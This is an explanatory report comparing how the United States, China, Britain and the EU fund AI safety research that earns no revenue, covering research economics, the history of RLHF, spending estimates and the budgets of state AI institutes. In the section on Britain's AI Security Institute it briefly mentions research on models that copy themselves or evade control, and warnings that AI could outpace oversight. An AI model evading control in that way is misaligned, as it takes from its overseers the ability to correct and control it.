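# Who pays for AI safety research that earns no revenue: the United States, China, Britain and the European Union compared

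## Why companies underpay for some safety research

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems can cause harm and how to prevent it. It includes tests for dangerous abilities, methods of training a system to do what people want (called alignment), tools for inspecting what happens inside a model, and theory about how more capable systems might fail. AI companies do a good deal of this work because part of it improves their products. Non-commercial safety research is the part that brings the payer no revenue or product advantage in the near term. The United States, China, Britain and the European Union each rely on a different mix of governments, charities and companies to pay for it.

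The reason to doubt that companies alone will pay for enough AI safety research that earns no revenue comes from an argument two American economists made about research in general around 1960.

### Research that the payer cannot keep

Richard Nelson published "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" in 1959. The benefits of basic research come through later inventions, and nobody can predict which inventions those will be or who will make them. Nelson (2006) stood by most of the paper in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*. In the abstract, he still held that the range of inventions is unpredictable but often large, and that the research results therefore belong in the public domain.

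Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gave the general form of the argument. Research produces information, which is hard to sell. Copying it costs almost nothing, so any buyer can undercut the seller by passing it on. Buyers can't judge its value until they have seen it, and by then they don't need to pay for it. Using the information reveals at least some of it, and employees take it with them when they change jobs.

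Patents prevent only some of these leaks. Arrow gives the example of a metal that elaborate tests show can resist high heat. To capture the full value of that finding, a patent holder would have to charge everyone who uses the metal for its heat resistance, every researcher whom the finding prompts to test related metals, and everyone who benefits from what those researchers find. No workable patent law would allow this. Research can also fail, and a company cannot buy insurance against failure because an insured inventor has less reason to succeed.

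Arrow concluded that private firms invest too little in research, especially in basic research, which serves only as an input to more research. The San Francisco Fed's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998) extends the point to some applied research, where rivals can "free-ride" on another firm's improvements. Arrow also argued that a company that keeps a result to itself prevents others from using it. If the result were a safety method, everyone else's systems would be less safe than they could be.

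A public good is something that others can use without paying for it and without using it up, such as a published finding. Appropriability is the share of a result's total benefit that its funder can keep.

Suppose a study costs $10 million and is worth $100 million to society, including the company that pays for it. If the company receives 5% of the benefit, it gets back $5 million and loses $5 million, so it declines to fund the study, even though society would have gained $90 million. A profit-seeking company pays for a study only if its own share of the benefit exceeds the cost, while society gains whenever the total benefit exceeds the cost. With a 5% share, the company turns down every study whose total benefit is less than twenty times its cost.

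The 5% is only an illustration. A textbook page, Lumen Learning's *Why the Private Sector Underinvests in Innovation*, reports that inventors typically keep between a third and a half of the benefit. If the company kept a third, the same study would return $33 million and the company would pay for it. An online essay, *R&D is a huge externality, so why do markets do so much*, starts from a far lower share, around 2%, and so has to explain why private firms spend $463 billion a year on research and development against the public sector's $138 billion. The theory allows for company research, but predicts that companies will favour research whose benefits they can keep. The question for AI safety is which parts of the field offer such benefits.

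### Safety work that sells and safety work that does not

A fair amount of safety research earns revenue. Customers pay for chatbots that follow instructions and block the kind of misuse that would embarrass a business. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives the example of hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. Unreliability keeps banks and other cautious customers away, so a company that fixed it would gain a large advantage over its rivals. Trout expects competition to produce plenty of safety work on frequent, visible faults like these.

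A company that pays for safety work may not get the full return on it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one AI provider serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. The provider decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each firm over fees. The firms can add safety training of their own, and competition generally pushes them to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider, however, may spend too little, because its training benefits every firm but its fees capture only part of that benefit. The model covers everyday errors, not catastrophes.

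Other safety work has no buyer. Theory about systems that do not yet exist is basic research in Arrow's sense. A negative result showing that a promising method fails mostly saves others from trying it. Some methods are useful mainly to rivals, for instance because the company that paid for them builds its models differently.

A company's return can be negative when it pays for a test that may delay a release. Suppose the $10 million study is a safety test with a one-in-five chance of finding a flaw that holds up a product and costs the company $50 million in sales. That adds an expected loss of $10 million, so running the test leaves the company $15 million worse off on average. Rivals would pick up many of the lost sales, so the cost to society is much smaller than the cost to the company.

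Companies also have less reason to fund work on rare catastrophes because outsiders would bear much of the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science for governments, gives this as one reason companies may lack sufficient incentive to invest in reducing harm, and adds that firms that spend heavily on it may fall behind faster competitors. Trout argues that companies do neglect such risks, citing press accounts of rushed safety evaluations and a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have more or much more priority.

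This evidence is only suggestive. The survey records opinions, and Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and favours compulsory insurance. The previous year's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) acknowledged that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, and its argument that companies underinvest rested on economic theory and studies of other industries. The theory seems sound for the kinds of work just described, but nobody has measured the size of the shortfall well.

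### How training from human feedback crossed the line

The boundary between the two kinds of work also moves. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI brought to market. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to a set of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked several machine-written answers to the same prompt from best to worst. The researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings, and then trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

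Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) started as a safety project. Paul Christiano, who worked on it at OpenAI from 2017, recalled in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that most machine learning researchers had considered training on expensive human judgments impractical. He expected the simple version to run into trouble as systems grew more capable, and wanted it built so that people could start working on fixes. A larger OpenAI team had it running on language models in 2019. After a follow-up paper, the method looked ready for production, and some of the team began applying it to OpenAI's product. That effort later became a separate team. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (January 2022) announced that the resulting models, called InstructGPT, were now the default on its service for developers. The company wrote that this was the first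 time its alignment research had gone into its product.

The commercial appeal is clear from the results. Ouyang and colleagues found that the contractors preferred the new model to a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original with 175 billion. The safety gains were more mixed. On tasks where the answer should have stuck to a supplied text, the share of answers with invented information fell from 41% to 21%. Toxic answers fell by about a quarter when the prompt asked for respectful answers, and measures of bias did not improve significantly. Because one procedure produced both the commercial and the safety benefits, it is hard to see how its cost could be divided between them. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) makes the same point in general terms, giving RLHF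 a safety rationale and noting that the method also makes an erratic raw model usable.

Knowledge of RLHF also spread to other companies in the ways Arrow had described. OpenAI published its papers, and Geoffrey Irving, who had started its language-model team, left for DeepMind. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how quickly other AI labs adopted the method, and lists DeepMind's GopherCite and Sparrow among the early systems.

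People still disagree about how much money RLHF made. Christiano argued that it mattered little to revenue at the time, since training on good examples alone would have worked nearly as well. In the comments on Christiano's post, Oliver Habryka credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success and guessed that ChatGPT was equivalent to some $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano eventually accepted that ChatGPT might have raised a year's total AI investment by 2 to 5%, but the two never agreed on how much of that to credit to RLHF. These are guesses, and Christiano was defending his own past work. Either way, a safety method had become a standard part of a product within five years.

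Funders therefore need to keep updating their lists of which topics are commercial. In 2017 there was no chatbot business for RLHF to improve. By 2025 Trout described refining RLHF as routine work that companies already do extensively, and thought a shortage was more likely in newer, more exploratory research, such as attempts to build systems that are safe by design. Outside funding adds the most before a method has a market, when the method's value is also hardest to judge.

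### Reputation, hiring and liability

Companies do pay for safety research that no customer has asked for, because they want to protect their reputations, recruit researchers and avoid lawsuits. Some of these motives give them reason to fund a wider range of research than others do.

Reputation gives companies a good reason to reduce faults that customers can check, such as how often a chatbot invents facts. But a rare disaster would damage the whole industry, so each company is tempted to let the others pay to prevent it. Trout compares AI with the American nuclear industry after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant. The plants' owners realised that one careless operator could ruin them all, so they set up a joint institute that inspects plants and conducts research. It has worked unusually well, but the owners set it up after the accident, and it had the backing of a federal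 regulator that could revoke licences. Trout sees the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' own safety association, as at most an early form of such a body.

The need to hire researchers probably leads companies further into unprofitable topics. Arrow noted that researchers work partly for reasons other than money. To hire scarce researchers who care about safety, a company may have to let them study and publish what they think is important, including theory. But it will do this only as long as it values those researchers more than other uses of the same salaries and computers. Trout recounts that OpenAI disbanded its team dedicated to controlling future superhuman systems.

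Liability makes a company pay only for harm that a court can trace to it and that it can afford. Trout considered a claim of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers could cover, and concluded that a lack of assets was not the main problem. Companies racing for market share worry more about falling behind than about an unlikely lawsuit.

Even if liability worked perfectly, it would reward a company only for harm avoided in its own products. Suppose the $100 million benefit in the earlier example consists entirely of avoided harm, spread evenly over ten companies. The company that pays for the research gets $10 million and just breaks even. If there were only two companies, it would get $50 million and would gladly pay. Trout proposes a single insurer owned jointly by the AI companies, which is attractive partly because it would collect the savings from all of them. Trout concedes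 that even this insurer would not fund speculative new ways of building AI that had no bearing on existing products.

### Other payers, and how to judge their money

Unless a law requires companies to devote a fixed share of their spending to safety, safety research beyond their commercial interest needs funders who do not expect a return. Arrow named governments, philanthropy and research institutes backed by industry. The list is now slightly longer: government institutes that test AI systems, public agencies that give grants to universities, the Chinese state, which directs research, funds that pool government, company and charitable money, foundations and individual donors, charities that hold shares in AI companies, and the companies themselves, to the extent that they spend beyond their commercial interest.

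It matters who pays for the research. Nelson came to see "market failure" as half an explanation, because it explains why companies do too little research but not what universities or public laboratories do well. Nelson preferred to study innovation systems, the networks of ministries, funders, universities, companies and charities through which a country or bloc pays for and carries out research. In such a system, the conditions attached to funding matter as well as the amount.

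Durability is how likely funding is to survive a change of government, strategy, donor or share price. It depends on four questions:

- How long does the commitment run? A research programme may need several years, and many public budgets last for one.
- How many payers are there? If one of ten leaves, the work can usually go on.
- Who can end it? It may take a vote of parliament, or one person's change of mind.
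- What income does it rest on? Taxes, an endowment, product sales and the price of a company's shares rise and fall for different reasons.

Independence is how free researchers are to choose questions, get access to models and publish findings the payer dislikes. Its opposite is capture, the bending of questions, methods or publication towards the payer's interest, which can happen without anyone giving an order. Four more questions bear on it:

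- Who picks the topic?
- Who controls access? Many tests require the model itself, or large amounts of computing power, and the company under study may own both.
- Who can stop publication? A right to review a paper before release can become a veto if the researchers need the next grant.
- Whose wealth depends on the result? This includes the donor's wealth and the researchers' own, if either holds shares in an AI company.

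## How the spending is counted

There is no agreed figure for what the world spends on AI safety research. For charitable giving in 2024 alone, published numbers can be used to reach totals from about $50 million to $750 million. The gap arises mostly because people who estimate the spending follow much the same steps but make different choices, and little of it comes from arithmetic errors.

### The steps of an estimate

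An estimate starts with a definition of safety. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, defines it very broadly in *Still a drop in the bucket*, as anything commonly linked to AI safety or security. ETO staff trained a model to find papers that fit this definition, and they warn that the model sometimes picks the wrong ones. People who track grants often count only work on severe risks from advanced systems.

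Many organisations fit only partly within any definition of AI safety research. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026) is a set of notes by a contractor for MATS, a research training programme, who spent several weeks mapping the field's staff and spending. The contractor came across a group that collects stories of mental illness linked to chatbots, and a scheme for young researchers that puts perhaps 10 to 25% of its effort into AI risk. Anyone adding up the spending has to decide whether to count the group and how much of the scheme to include.

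Counting only research also changes the answer. One public dataset lists about $764 million in safety grants from 2005 to mid-2026. Its compiler classes $326 million of that, or 43%, as field-building, which includes fellowships and funds that pass money on to others. But the category also includes the start-up money for Britain's state institute, AISI, which does a lot of research. Leaving out field-building would therefore understate research spending, and including all of it would overstate that spending.

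The payers in the dataset are charities, governments and one industry fund. The total excludes about $268 million of venture capital for safety start-ups because those investors expect a return. The dataset lists no Chinese funders.

Anyone estimating the spending also has to choose whether to count pledges or actual payments. The FTX Future Fund, a charity funded by a cryptocurrency exchange, pledged about $160 million when it opened in 2022, though not all of that was for AI. The exchange collapsed that November. The dataset includes $18.7 million in grants from the fund to named AI safety recipients, while another estimate puts the fund's AI safety giving at $32 million.

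Many headline figures cover several years. Canada's government announced 50 million Canadian dollars over five years for its AI safety institute. At 73 US cents to the Canadian dollar, that is $36.5 million, which the dataset records as a single grant. Divided evenly over the five years, it is $7.3 million a year. Australia's $19.7 million over four years is likewise $4.9 million a year. Dividing evenly is a guess, because a new institute usually takes time to hire people.

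Charities' multi-year grants also need to be spread over the years they cover. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), committed $55 million over five years to found the Georgetown centre that now runs the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). Counting the whole grant in 2019 would make spending appear to jump that year and fall in 2020.

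A list that includes both a donor and its recipient can count the same money twice. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) ran a $20 million safety programme, of which $5 million came from Open Philanthropy. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants, also got about 40% of its 2022 income from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's itemised grants in the dataset come to $177 million and its annual totals to about $304 million. These figures cover much the same giving, so adding them would also count money twice.

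### Guessing at company budgets

AI companies don't publish what they spend on safety, so outsiders usually start from staff numbers. One estimate for 2023 put the spending at $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. It assumed that each of four companies had between 5 and 40 safety researchers, and roughly doubled the total salary bill to cover other costs. The doubling was based on the tax returns of two non-profits, whose total costs were 1.6 and 3.3 times their wage bills. A company that runs experiments on its largest models probably spends far more on computing than either non-profit.

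Staff counts are no more reliable. In the column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) made a rough count of safety staff. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, the count was about 373 of more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. About 200 of them worked at OpenAI, where a headcount from September 2025 had found 15 technical safety staff and 10 in governance. Hiring is unlikely to explain an eightfold difference in six months, so the two counts probably defined safety staff differently.

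The 2023 estimate used a cost of $600,000 a year for each person at OpenAI and Anthropic. At that rate, Olson's 373 people would cost about $224 million a year, seven times the 2023 estimate's total. The two figures cover slightly different sets of companies, and both use the same multiplier for computing.

Counting publications is not a reliable way to measure spending on safety. In *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety*, Finke used a language model to classify 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers by title. The safety share of Anthropic's posts fell over time, while OpenAI's rose. Readers pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate site, which Finke had not searched. Their more basic objection was that companies rarely publish the work that makes their best models more capable. A company's published research can therefore look much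 more devoted to safety than its budget is.

### Whether government money overtook philanthropy

The $764 million dataset only partly supports its compiler's conclusion that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. Such a shift would affect how long the funding is likely to last.

Over the whole period, the grants come to about $415 million from philanthropy, $339 million from governments and $9 million from the industry fund. The government entries include $159 million for Britain's AISI, $74 million for a programme at ARIA (a British agency that funds high-risk research), $36.5 million for Canada, $20 million for the NSF and $19.7 million for Australia. Replacing Open Philanthropy's itemised grants with its annual totals raises the philanthropic total to about $543 million.

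The claim might still hold for single years. In 2023 Britain announced £100 million, or $125 million, for the taskforce that became AISI. That year Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main funder is the investor Jaan Tallinn, spent about $30 million. The dataset lists $42 million for the fund in 2023 because it includes grants for other causes. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts the AI share of the fund's 2025 grants at about 86%. If the whole British announcement is counted in 2023, it is well above the two charities' combined $76 million. If it is instead counted at about £50 million a year, the institute's approximate annual budget, it comes to $62.5 million. Adding the US government's share of the NSF programme for that year brings the public total to about $70 million, roughly level with the charities.

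For 2024, government funding looks larger than the charities' grants. The British institute, the NSF and two other American programmes total about $90 million, even without ARIA. The two charities' listed grants total between $52 million and $74 million, depending on whether one uses Open Philanthropy's grants database or its statement of what it spent on technical safety.

But those lists miss a lot of giving. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) put climate philanthropy at $9–15 billion in 2023, about 20 times what philanthropy gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI safety and security, which covers policy work and training as well as research. The range is rough because the multiple of 20 is approximate, but Coefficient was arguing that the field has too little money, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the total.

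Governments became major payers in 2023 and probably passed the two charities' listed grants in 2024. There is no good evidence that they passed philanthropy as a whole, and in 2026 they almost certainly did not. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that Coefficient expected to make around $1 billion in AI grants that year from its main donor's money alone. Not all of that will pay for research, but it is more than the dataset's total since 2005.

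Totals for 2026 can count the same money twice or rely on projections. A July 2026 guide for people seeking grants includes a table of funders and warns that some money appears in more than one row. Coefficient, for example, supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that also makes grants. The guide's figure for Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, is based on a running total on Longview's website. That total rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026, and the guide doubles the $177 million increase to get $354 million for the year. But large gifts arrive unevenly, and if giving in the second half fell back to the 2025 rate of about $60 million a year, the 2026 figure would be $207 million.

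### Counting papers and people

Counts of papers allow some comparison between countries without the complications of exchange rates and multi-year pledges. The newest figures in ETO's *AI safety* cover 2019 to 2024. "Highly cited" here means in the most-cited tenth of each year's safety papers.

| Country | Safety papers, 2019–2024 | Growth over the period | Share of all safety papers | Share of highly cited safety papers |
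|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 21% | 30% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 12% | 16% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 5% | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 4% | 6% |

China is clearly second, and its output is growing much faster than America's. Its true share is probably higher, because ETO leaves out papers published only in Chinese. These figures don't include a total for the European Union. In the previous release, which covered 2018 to 2023, the share for authors at European institutions was 18%.

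The earlier release had about 45,000 papers, of which 30%, or about 13,500, had American authors. The newer one has fewer American papers, even though it drops 2018 and adds 2024, when far more people were publishing on safety. ETO probably changed its data or its classifier between the releases, so the drop in the American share from 30% to 21% is weak evidence of a real decline.

ETO put safety at about 2% of all AI research from 2018 to 2023. National shares are harder to find. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported that 5% of American AI papers between 2017 and 2021 concerned safety, based on ETO's first count.

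*How much of ML research is about AI safety* is a more recent count that covers only the three leading machine learning conferences. A language model classified 55,794 accepted papers by their titles and abstracts, using a narrower definition of safety that excluded work on fairness and factual errors. Safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% (999 papers) in 2026, with one of that year's three conferences still to come. A full-text search found links to known safety organisations or funders in only 150 of the 954 safety papers from 2026 that could be retrieved.

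That result suggests that adding up grants undercounts the spending. The search used a fixed list of organisations and missed perhaps a tenth of the affiliations, but most of these papers still seem to come from researchers whom the safety funders don't support. Their salaries probably come from ordinary university and company budgets, and no list of safety grants includes that money.

Headcounts have the opposite weakness, because they can miss people the counter doesn't know about. The September 2025 count found about 1,100 full-time workers at safety organisations, up from 400 in 2022. Around 600 did technical work and the rest worked on policy, advocacy and similar jobs. A researcher at one Berkeley centre replied that the centre had about 18 technical safety staff, not the 10 counted, and that many Chinese groups were missing. About 45 of the 1,100, or 4%, were at Chinese organisations,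 compared with China's 12% share of papers. Ten of those 45 were counted at the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing institutes that has no staff of its own, according to the contractor who worked for MATS.

### Safety spending against AI investment

Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) estimates AI investment in 2026 at about $1 trillion worldwide, including $581 billion in the United States. The bank's economists subtracted the big American cloud companies' 2022 capital spending from their current level, reasoning that nearly all the growth since then has gone into AI. They added private and foreign companies and, where they could, removed leases that another company might already report as hardware. As a rough check, Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast of $957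 billion in capital spending in 2026 for nine American and Chinese cloud companies, though that includes spending unrelated to AI.

Coefficient's expected $1 billion is 0.1% of $1 trillion; a 1% share would be $10 billion. Spending by other donors, governments and the companies' own safety teams would raise the total. If it reached $3 billion, which is a generous guess, safety's share would still be only 0.3%.

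The ratio compares AI investment, which mostly buys chips and buildings, with safety grants, which mostly pay people. Safety accounted for 3.4% of staff at the four companies, by Olson's count, and 8.3% of papers at the 2026 conferences. It would be fairer to compare spending on safety research with spending on all AI research, but that again requires the companies' accounts.

The two largest unknowns are company budgets and Chinese spending. Computing is the hardest part of company budgets to see. If a company gave its safety team ten times as many chips, Olson's count would stay the same. ETO's 6,772 papers are evidence of a large research effort in China, but they don't show who paid for it or how much it cost.

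## Government AI institutes in Britain, the United States and the European Union

A state institute is a government body that studies and tests advanced AI. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The European Union's AI Office does similar work and also enforces the EU's AI law. Taxpayers fund all three, so their tests don't have to make money. But ministers and legislators set purposes for the funding before researchers receive it, and the institutes depend on AI companies for access to unreleased models.

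### Britain: the money and the ministry

AISI began as a taskforce in 2023 with £100 million. It became the AI Safety Institute that November and then received roughly £50 million a year. In the 2025 spending review, which set ministries' budgets for several years, the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, pledged £240 million, Out-Law News reported. That would be £80 million a year over three years, or £60 million a year over four. In mid-2026 the institute, now called the AI Security Institute, gave its funding as £66 million per financial year.

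Chancellor John Healey added £120 million in October 2026. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the money is for testing new systems, research into AI's abilities and risks, and technical standards. The Treasury did not say what period the money covers, though it described another item in the same package as £10 million per year. Spread over three years, £120 million would raise AISI's annual budget from £66 million to £106 million. If AISI had to spend it all in one year, its budget would rise to £186 million for that year only. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted the sum to $161 million, which is about sixteen times what CAISI gets in a year.

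AISI receives this money through a ministry. The Treasury agrees a total with the ministry, Parliament approves the ministry's budget each year, and ministers decide how much goes to the institute. A new government can reopen its predecessor's spending plans. No act of Parliament created AISI, so ministers can rename, move or close it without new legislation.

So far, governments of both main parties have kept Britain's institute. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded it, and Labour increased its budget after winning the 2024 election. Andy Burnham, the current Prime Minister, credited Sunak with setting it up and called it "a global asset" at a November hearing, according to the transcript that the Labour MP Liam Byrne (2026) published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. That is a more durable record than most AI safety funders have, though it covers only three years.

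Ministers seem to have moved the AI Security Institute (AISI) from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, where it began, to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister. The government's central web page for AISI lists it under the Cabinet Office, but the institute's own website still listed it under the science department at the end of November 2026. The central page is probably right and the institute's website out of date, because Burnham reorganised the centre of government in July, as the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) sets out, and the Cabinet Office announced AISI's new vice-chair in September.

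The vice-chair, Jade Leung, is also security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). This taskforce is separate from the one that became AISI. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported that it belongs to the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. These changes bring AISI closer to the prime minister, who can act on its warnings, but also make its standing depend more on how much the prime minister cares about AI.

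### What AISI buys with it

In mid-2026 AISI had more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. It also gave some grants to outside researchers. Its job advertisements in 2025 offered technical staff roughly £65,000 to £145,000 a year. That is high for the British civil service, but well below the $600,000 a year that one estimate for 2023 used as the cost of a safety researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic. AISI has nevertheless hired people who led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

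AISI does research and gives advice. It can tell a company that its model is dangerous, but it can't order the company to act. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would give the institute binding regulatory functions. The minister replied that its job is to research the most serious emerging risks, such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, criminal misuse and autonomous systems, and that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems where people use them (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

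The British government changed the institute's name from Safety to Security in February 2025. In the announcement, carried in ADS Group's *UK AI Security Institute established*, the government promised closer work with the national security community, including the National Cyber Security Centre. It also argued on economic grounds that a stronger institute would raise public confidence in AI and so speed up its use. AI Now, an American research institute critical of the AI industry, objected to a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It saw the change as a turn towards using advanced AI in defence, which it considered inherently risky because the models have security weaknesses.

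AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, played down the renaming. The cybersecurity journalist Raywood quoted him as saying that the focus had been on security from the start. The founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, partly supports this, as it put "both AI safety and security" within the institute's scope. But the institute did add a new team on criminal misuse with the renaming.

AISI's list of research areas in mid-2026, more than a year after the renaming, suggests that its research changed less than the new name implies. The list includes cyber misuse, but also alignment, control of somewhat misaligned models, whether models can copy themselves or evade control, and how AI might influence people's views. AISI has since published a large study of AI persuasion in *Science*. A narrow security agency might have dropped alignment and control research. The list doesn't show how AISI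 divides its staff and computing among these topics, though, so the balance could have shifted a good deal without any topic disappearing.

In late November 2026 AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they stressed that this was highly uncertain. AISI also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

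Burnham read two passages of the letter to MPs the day after it was dated and published the full letter that afternoon. Neither passage included a request for money or new powers. This is fairly good evidence that AISI can give ministers alarming news about the technology and see it published. It is weaker evidence that AISI could publish something that embarrassed the government, because Burnham had already decided to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency and the letter helped him make the case for that.

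### The United States: how Congress pays

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023, without a separate act of Congress, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, complained at the time that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre's new duties included assessing foreign AI systems and resisting foreign rules that might burden American companies.

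In 2026 the administration renamed it again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's budget documents for 2027 use the earlier name, CAISI.

Congress controls the centre mainly through funding. Each year the President sends Congress a budget request. House and Senate committees write their own versions of the spending bill, a step known as markup, and the two chambers then agree on one text for the President to sign. The result is an appropriation, money that a legislature votes for a public body, usually for one year. The law gives NIST a large sum for its laboratories, and an accompanying statement divides part of that sum between topics.

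Congress required NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI in fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September. Up to $10 million of that was for CAISI, but Congress did not guarantee the centre any money.

For 2026, NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* shows $56 million for AI and an existing base of $11 million for CAISI, each $1 million more than in Congress's instructions. NIST doesn't explain the difference. The $11 million may include shared costs that Congress didn't count. NIST may also have put $1 million more into AI than the minimum and counted that money as CAISI's, but that would take CAISI above Congress's ceiling.

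The 2027 request also exists in two versions. The budget submission adds $16 million to a base of $11 million, for a total of $27 million. *NIST Budget Update*, a set of June slides by Gates and Szakal (2026), shows a rise from $11 million to $28 million. The submission starts from a 2026 budget that NIST had already raised by $0.9 million for inflation, while the slides start from the budget before that adjustment. The extra $1 million in the slides is the inflation adjustment for all of NIST's AI work, which Gates and Szakal attribute entirely to CAISI.

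| $ million | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | 2027 House markup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, by NIST's count | not listed | 11 | 27 or 28 | not listed |
| All NIST AI work | 51 | 56 | 73 | not listed |
| NIST laboratories | 857 | 844 | 729 | 725 |
| All of NIST, without projects that members of Congress added | 1,157 | 1,184 | 854 | 1,025 |

The CAISI increase is the only programme increase in the NIST request. The administration wanted to cut the laboratories' overall budget by about 14%. Quantum research would lose 32% of its budget and biotechnology 35%, after inflation. The House committee restored a manufacturing programme that the administration wanted to end, but gave the laboratories slightly less than the administration requested.

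In mid-June the House and Senate were still working on their separate versions. When Congress misses the 1 October start of the fiscal year, it usually passes a stopgap law that keeps agencies close to the previous year's spending. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November carried by ABC News, still lists the centre's allocation as $10 million a year, so the increase had apparently not arrived.

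### What the American increase is for

NIST says the increase is meant to accelerate AI innovation, the global adoption of American AI, and "America’s technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". About $11 million would pay for rapid tests of what American and foreign systems can do, where they are vulnerable and whether they threaten national security. Another $5 million would pay for research and for publishing evaluations, with the added aim of "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values".

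The tests would cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, Chinese models and general AI progress. Much of this is safety research, but NIST's description mentions neither alignment nor the control of misaligned systems, both of which AISI lists among its research areas. The American programme is mainly about what people could do with a model, with much less on how a model might act by itself.

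NIST planned to create 34 posts with the money, including five AI research scientists, five evaluation scientists and two specialists in offensive cyber operations. All but three administrative posts would have a salary of $143,913 or $169,279. NIST expected about a quarter of the posts to be vacant on average in the first year, so it budgeted only $5.1 million of the $16 million for pay and benefits. It planned to spend $3 million on research contracts and most of the rest on outside services, communications and equipment.

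A bigger appropriation doesn't guarantee that the work gets done. In 2025 NIST committed $38 million of its $51 million for AI. Its AI programme had 81 approved posts and the equivalent of 67 full-time staff. It planned to commit $70 million in 2026, including about $14 million carried over from earlier years. These figures suggest that staffing was a constraint as well as money, though they cover all of NIST's AI work and CAISI may have spent its share faster.

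CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. According to the Associated Press report, the centre hired a director in April 2026 and the government fired that person within days. A replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since been acting director. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. They spoke anonymously because they feared consequences for people still working there. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre.

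By August the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and Congress had begun to ask why. The White House has not publicly explained the change. Unpublished tests can still help officials decide whether a model is dangerous, but university researchers in London and engineers at other companies cannot use them. The centre is still publicly funded, but it no longer provides a public good to these outside users.

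A rule in NIST's 2027 budget request could further limit publication. Under new government-wide guidance, NIST may not use federal money to publish research results unless a law requires publication or a federal agency has approved it in advance. NIST says the rule is meant to avoid paying for research and then paying again to publish it. The rule may mostly affect journal fees, but it also allows an agency to refuse approval.

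### The European Union: a regulator that buys research

The European Commission, the EU's executive, created the AI Office in 2024. Its staff enforce the parts of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, that cover general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots. They also study the risks from these models and help companies interpret the Act. Someone who designs a test for a dangerous ability may be doing research and preparing an enforcement case at the same time, so it is hard to tell from the office's total budget how much it spends on research.

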